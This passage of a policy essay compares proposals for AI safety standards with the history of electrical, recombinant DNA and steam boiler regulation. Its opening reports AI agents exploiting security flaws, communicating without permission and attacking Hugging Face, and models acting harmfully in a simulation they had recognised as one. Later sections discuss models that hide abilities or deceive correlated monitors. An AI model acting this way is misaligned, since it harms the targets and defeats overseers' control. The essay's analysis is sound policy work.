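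Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. A standards committee could turn this simulation into a test. The result calls for caution, however, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

People can receive a warning and still not learn enough from it. On 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents caused an outage on an internal system. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, repaired the security flaw that the agents had used and restarted work on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating without permission again, because OpenAI had not addressed their willingness to look for another flaw. Similarly, Atkinson's mill insurer dealt with faulty lanterns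 only after Atkinson had reviewed many years of fire reports together.

Comparing AI incidents in that way would require a common format. The Commission published a template for serious incidents in November 2025, while California asks for much less information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and proposed including near misses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such events systematically and allow deeper investigation of the worst. If every developer did this, a committee could see whether the same failure had occurred at several companies.

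People who report problems also need protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. An engineer who noticed something like the German wiki might have no protection under either law, since the event may have been neither catastrophic nor illegal.

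Companies also need encouragement to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, the developers that share most will face the most scrutiny. They suggest allowing anonymous, combined reports, similar to the tables in which Underwriters Laboratories listed factories' scores under code letters. Anonymity would suit routine near misses better than serious break-ins, where the victims need to know who was responsible.

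Finally, a count of incidents means little without a count of the occasions when one could have happened. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The models had behaved no better, but the second rate is about 2,600 times lower because the wider search included many transcripts from tasks unrelated to hacking. For someone writing rules about hacking tests, the first rate is closer to the right one, even though that search missed an incident. For the Hugging Face attack, METR could say only that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, because OpenAI withheld some of the numbers as intellectual property.

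## Which institutional features could put AI standards ahead of accidents

Seven features of the electrical system might help AI standards arrive before serious accidents: deliberately causing failures in the laboratory, a gatekeeper, assessors whose pay does not depend on the result, data on small incidents, provisional rules, balanced voting and legal force. Electricity alone is a weak test of these features, because it is a single case and its institutions developed together. Adding two other cases makes the test more rigorous: recombinant DNA, which had rules before any known accident, and steam boilers, which exploded for decades before American engineers agreed on a code.

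### The seven features in electricity and AI

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) jammed motors and tied down switches to find out how a product would fail before customers did. AI developers and government testers already do much the same when they attack a model's safeguards or test it with them off. But outside testers often get too little time and access, and in 2026 several tests of hacking ability reached real companies. Shared test sites with realistic but sealed-off networks would make the tests safer, and a legal right to examine a model's internals would make them more informative.

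A gatekeeper can refuse a product or installation before anyone uses it. New York's fire underwriters could refuse a building's wiring wherever the owner could not afford to go without insurance. No American agency has that power over frontier models, and the executive order of June 2026 forbids agencies from requiring approval before release. Congress could create a gatekeeper. The Center for Democracy and Technology's list of current proposals includes a government body that would assess AI systems and approve them before release. A gatekeeper would also need power over a company's internal use of its models, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

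UL's test fee did not depend on the result, though its later inspection fees did. Under the White House accord, each AI company chooses and pays its own auditor. The best evidence on how such an arrangement affects honesty comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, an Indian state that required them to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

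The researchers changed how audits worked at a randomly chosen half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, had engineers repeat about a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy. Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Auditors under the new one were 80 per cent less likely to do so. Even auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Pollution then fell, mostly at the dirtiest factories.

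The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI company's controls. Still, a levy on developers could fund a similar pool for AI audits. Random assignment would work only if there were enough qualified auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes independent assessors as a relatively small part of Britain's AI assurance market.

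The mill insurers learned what to fix from frequent small fires, few of which were large enough to ruin an insurer. AI has had many near misses, but California and the EU do not generally require developers to report them. A legal duty to log them in a common format would give standards committees something closer to an insurer's loss record.

The factory mutuals revised their list of approved fittings every quarter, and UL had requirements for hoverboards within months of the first fires. AI has partial equivalents in UL 3115, AIUC-1 and the EU's code of practice, but no organization yet has the staff and authority to revise tests for frontier models every few months. A government institute such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do this if Congress gave it funding and a timetable.

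The National Electrical Code's mixed panels make it hard for one industry to write its own rules, although steel companies bypassed them in 1980 by packing the final vote with their supporters. AI standards bodies have no comparable balance that outsiders can check. Publishing voters' affiliations and limiting any one group's share of the votes would help, provided both rules applied to every vote, including the final one.

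Sellers could ignore the e-bike standard for 44 months, until New York City made certification compulsory. In late 2026, some AI rules have legal force, including the yearly audits that Illinois requires, but the White House accord has none. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some weight in American courts through negligence law. In a 1932 case they cite, tugs commonly went without radio receivers, but the court still faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could likewise use a voluntary standard to decide what a careful developer would have done. But such a case begins only after someone has suffered a loss. A law that names a standard and specifies what companies must do if it is late could take effect sooner.

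### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to continue after another scientist raised the possible dangers.

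In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. The following February, researchers met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California and agreed to resume the work under strict rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds medical research, issued guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few. Containment included the use of weakened bacteria that were meant to die outside the laboratory.

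The NIH acted as a gatekeeper because it could refuse to fund a laboratory that ignored the guidelines. It had no such power over private companies, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study written for an AI safety institute, reports that they followed the guidelines voluntarily. The rules were also provisional, and officials relaxed them as evidence came in. However, the field had no record of small accidents and few experimental results. It also lacked balanced voting, since most of the people who wrote the rules were scientists with their own reasons to resume the experiments and avoid government regulation.

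Most experts later concluded that the risk had been overstated. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the scientists who had seen no risk now appeared to be right. Both had helped to organise Asilomar, so they had little reason to belittle its purpose. By then, researchers had done millions of experiments without documented harm to public health. Grace reports disagreement over whether the scientists of 1975 should have known better. She also points out that a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, so the harmless outcome does not prove that they were a mistake.

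The case shows that scientists can write rules before an accident and loosen them when the danger turns out to be small. But we can't tell from it whether the rules would have prevented an accident, because one was probably never going to happen. One safeguard was certainly weaker than scientists had believed, because the disabled bacteria turned out to be hardier. A pause would also be harder to arrange for AI, because private investors pay for much of the research and a company that kept working could overtake its rivals.

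### Steam boilers

James Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he expected it to cause explosions, but other engineers built high-pressure engines soon after his patent expired in 1800. The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson describes the results in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Between 1816 and 1848, 233 explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people. Engineers added pressure-release valves and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing, partly because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and partly because operators overrode the devices to get more work done.

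The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years studying steamboat boiler explosions, with federal money for its experimental equipment. Its reports corrected popular errors about the causes and recommended how to build safer boilers. Congress passed a strong steamboat law in 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study, found that this law sharply reduced explosions at first, while an earlier law of 1838 did not. But the risk from boilers per passenger-mile had been falling steadily even before 1852, and the study suggests that federal research may have done more than regulation to make them safer.

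The 1852 law did not cover factory boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began in 1880, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded in its first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts published boiler rules three years later, and ASME formed a committee to write a code in 1911, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The code appeared in 1914–15 despite protests from some boiler makers and railway managers, and most states later made it law.

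The table compares the features that recombinant DNA research had by 1976 with those that American factory boilers had before the code.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA by 1976 | American factory boilers before 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate failure in the laboratory | Little evidence yet | Experiments from the steamboat era |
| Gatekeeper | The NIH, through its funding | Weak: an insurer with too few customers |
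| Assessors paid whatever the result | Unclear | Unclear |
| Small-incident data | None | Many explosions, though often not small |
| Provisional rules | Yes | No |
| Balanced voting | No, mostly scientists | No national code to vote on |
| Legal force | Condition of federal funding | No federal law; Massachusetts rules from 1908 |

Far more data existed on boiler accidents than on accidents in DNA research, yet the national boiler code took decades to appear. Accident data is therefore not enough if nobody has the power or the incentive to act on it.

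Between 1882 and 1892, about 20 of every 10,000 American boilers exploded each year, compared with about five in Britain and France and two in Germany, according to Fressoz in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. Part of the difference came from America's many forest sawmills, which often used poor machinery with little supervision.

France set safety standards for boilers in 1823, and Britain had none for factory boilers until 1902, but in the 1860s both countries had about six explosions per 10,000 boilers a year. The rate for British boilers that insurers inspected was much lower, at about two. Insurers visited five times a year and looked inside the boiler on one of those visits, while French state engineers came once a year and checked only the outside. Careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance, which would exaggerate the effect of the insurers' inspections. But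 the overall British rate fell in the 1870s as insurance spread, so the inspections were probably responsible for much of the improvement.

### Early ignorance and late resistance

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that could defeat any attempt to act before accidents happen. While a technology is new, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

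Steam engines illustrate both halves of the dilemma. France could impose standards in 1823 because it had only about two hundred engines. Britain already had thousands of boilers when Parliament took up the question in 1817, and changing them all would have been impractical. But the French rules came from academicians with no practical experience of safety valves. One rule required a second valve, locked so that workers could not tamper with it. An association of manufacturers in Mulhouse refused to apply the rules strictly, partly because nobody could check whether the locked valve had stuck.

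To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily correct and a range of technical options, so that society would not depend on just one. The DNA guidelines fit this advice well, because relaxing them required no one to scrap expensive equipment. French officials could also learn from explosions in England and the United States before any happened in France.

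*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but regulators can predict what its smoke will do. Control is also easier when a few competent organisations run the dangerous equipment, as with nuclear power, or when the risk comes from research rather than widespread use. It is harder when a technology with broad, loosely defined abilities spreads to many users.

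AI has characteristics of both kinds. An agent that breaks into a network often uses the same sort of flaw as a human hacker, so rule-writers can already require isolated test systems and limited permissions. Only a few companies train the most capable models. But millions of people use those models for purposes nobody listed in advance, and developers of open-weight models cannot recall them. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a good reason to start with known dangers and the companies that train frontier models, and to make rules about less familiar dangers easy to change. It is a weak reason to wait, because every month adds customers and products that a later rule would disrupt.

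### Standards that come too soon

A premature standard can also do harm. Strict British rules on insulation made electrical installation expensive, and critics blamed them for Britain's slow adoption of electricity. British engineers replied that looser American practice led to more accidents. Both could have been right, in which case the rules improved safety but slowed adoption.

A standard can also give official approval to a method that does not work. Leveson gives the example of a technique for aircraft software in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the majority answer wins. Suppose each of three versions gives the same wrong answer once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together in about

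3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 cases in a million

Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so separately written versions of a program may fail in the same cases. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 cases, and always in the same ones, their majority vote will also be wrong once in 1,000, over 300 times as often as if they failed independently. Government agencies had certified systems partly on the strength of this technique, but experiments cast doubt on the assumption of independence. An AI standard could repeat the mistake if it let a developer count several monitors as independent when they all ran on similar models.

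French boiler standards gave owners a different kind of false assurance. Compliance protected owners legally, but critics said that most accidents came from poor maintenance, which the standards did little to address. Leveson warns that companies may feel no duty to do more than a standard requires, and that people with a financial stake sometimes dominate the drafting of standards.

Standards can also protect an existing business. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built the world's largest gasometer, a tank for storing gas, in central Paris. Influential neighbours objected, but the government would have had to pay him heavy compensation to remove it, so it adopted safety rules instead. The rules made the tank safer but also made it easier to build others in French cities. An AI standard that only codified the leading developers' current practices could similarly make those practices harder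 to challenge.

Early rules do not always hold back invention, however. In 1828 France set the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall by formula:

*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. At five atmospheres, a boiler one metre wide needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick, but a tube ten centimetres wide needed only 3.7. The rule therefore favoured narrow tubes. Fressoz thinks this helped lead to the water-tube boiler, which heated water in many small tubes and became an international success.

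Leveson's remedy for premature standards is to set general criteria for an acceptable method instead of prescribing one, and to ensure that the people who choose the method are competent. This would let AI developers adopt better techniques as they appeared. But general criteria are only useful if an assessor can tell whether a developer has met them, and AI often lacks a reliable test. Where there is no such test, a provisional standard could require developers to publish their evidence without giving them a certificate that overstates it.

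### A disaster without small failures first

Electrical safety standards drew on evidence from frequent fires, most of them small. AI might cause a disaster with no smaller failures beforehand, for example if a model hid a dangerous ability until it had a chance to use it. Incident data would then arrive too late, however well the reporting system worked.

Tracking failures of individual safeguards could help AI standards improve before accidents happen. Suppose a dangerous action can succeed only if it gets past three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. All three will fail together once in a million attempts, but at least one will fail in about three attempts out of every hundred. In 10,000 attempts, a developer would expect about 300 in which a safeguard fails, and only a 1 per cent chance of a disaster. Aviation engineers already do roughly this by closely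 tracking minor failures that hurt nobody.

In nuclear power, layers of protection against rare accidents have worked sometimes, but not always. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no projected deaths from radiation, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. At Chernobyl in 1986, where a dangerous design combined with reckless operation, about 35 people died soon afterwards, and projections put later deaths from cancer at about 4,000. The calculation for AI has the same weakness as the one for aircraft software, because a model that could deceive one safeguard might deceive the others in the same way, leaving the developer with few warnings.

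Grace describes a further problem with precautions that only make a disaster less likely. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. This halves the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it only delays that by about a month. Preventing irreversible harm may require forbidding the experiment, as the DNA guidelines did for a few experiments. This makes a gatekeeper more important for the worst AI risks, but also harder to run well, because it would have to refuse some models on laboratory evidence alone. It would sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes would harm developers.

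### Where electricity and AI differ

Electrical engineers could calculate how much a wire would heat up before anyone installed it. No comparable theory tells AI developers everything that a new model will be able to do. This is the most basic of several differences that make the electrical system hard to copy:

| | Electricity | AI | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Well-understood physics for most hazards | No reliable way to predict a model's behaviour | Writing rules from calculation |
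| Effect of testing | A switch behaves the same in a laboratory | A model may behave differently under test | Trusting a good result |
| Change | Designs lasted for years | Developers may update a system within weeks | Keeping certificates current |
| Use | A product usually had one purpose | A model has thousands | Testing for misuse |
| Attackers | Rarely a concern | People search for ways past the safeguards | Estimating failure rates |
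| Losses | Usually one building at a time | One fault can affect many customers | Insurance and learning by trial and error |

Assessors of frontier models may face both rapid change and models that behave differently under test, and each problem makes the other worse. Frequent retesting could deal with rapid change if the tests were reliable. If a model behaved differently under test but stayed the same over time, a slow, thorough investigation could deal with that.

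Engineers in 1881 understood overheated wires, but aluminium wiring later failed in ways that UL had not anticipated, so the gap in scientific knowledge between electrical safety and AI is smaller than it seems. Early steam boilers are a closer match for AI because people used them widely before anyone understood why they exploded. Valves and plugs did not solve the explosion problem, but experiments helped. This suggests that safety research should come before any claim that a particular safeguard is sufficient.

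AI is also easier to deal with than electricity in some respects. Copies of a model are identical, and investigators can replay what an agent did. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can fix a fault for every customer at once, while dangerous wiring stayed in people's walls for decades. These advantages mostly help after someone has noticed a problem, so they make up for slow rules better than for unreliable tests.

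### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The evidence is strongest for a gatekeeper that also inspects. Insurers played this role for wiring and for many British boilers, the NIH did so for recombinant DNA, and a federal regulator used its power to seek recalls of unsafe hoverboards. Known dangers persisted for years where nobody was both able and willing to refuse unsafe equipment, as with e-bikes in New York and most American factory boilers. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, and insurers probably had some of the more careful customers. But the pattern holds across several technologies and more than a century.

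There is also strong support for deliberately making products fail in the laboratory. This let UL find faults before products went on sale, and experiments on boilers corrected mistaken ideas that had survived years of explosions. For AI, the support is strong for failures that testers can provoke but much weaker for models that can recognise a test. Paying auditors independently of the companies they audit has the best single piece of evidence, the randomised trial in Gujarat. That trial supports random assignment, central payment and repeat checks in combination, so a flat fee might achieve little if the company still chose its auditor.

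The evidence for provisional rules is good but narrower. The recombinant DNA and hoverboard cases show that such rules can be introduced quickly and revised as knowledge improves. Neither case shows how well they would work against a danger that was both new and real.

Legal force helps get a finished standard into use but does little to produce one sooner. Europe set legal deadlines for AI companies and then had to postpone them, partly because the standards were not ready. Laws can also have little effect on accidents, as happened with the American steamboat law of 1838.

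The evidence for using incident data is strong where small accidents are common. Using AI near misses in their place is only plausible, because nobody knows whether the failures developers have seen so far resemble the ones that would cause a disaster. The case for balanced voting is also only plausible. The steel companies' vote in 1980 shows how an unbalanced vote can distort a standard, but the DNA guidelines came early without balanced voting, and consulting more groups usually takes longer. Balanced voting may do more to make AI standards fair than to make them early.
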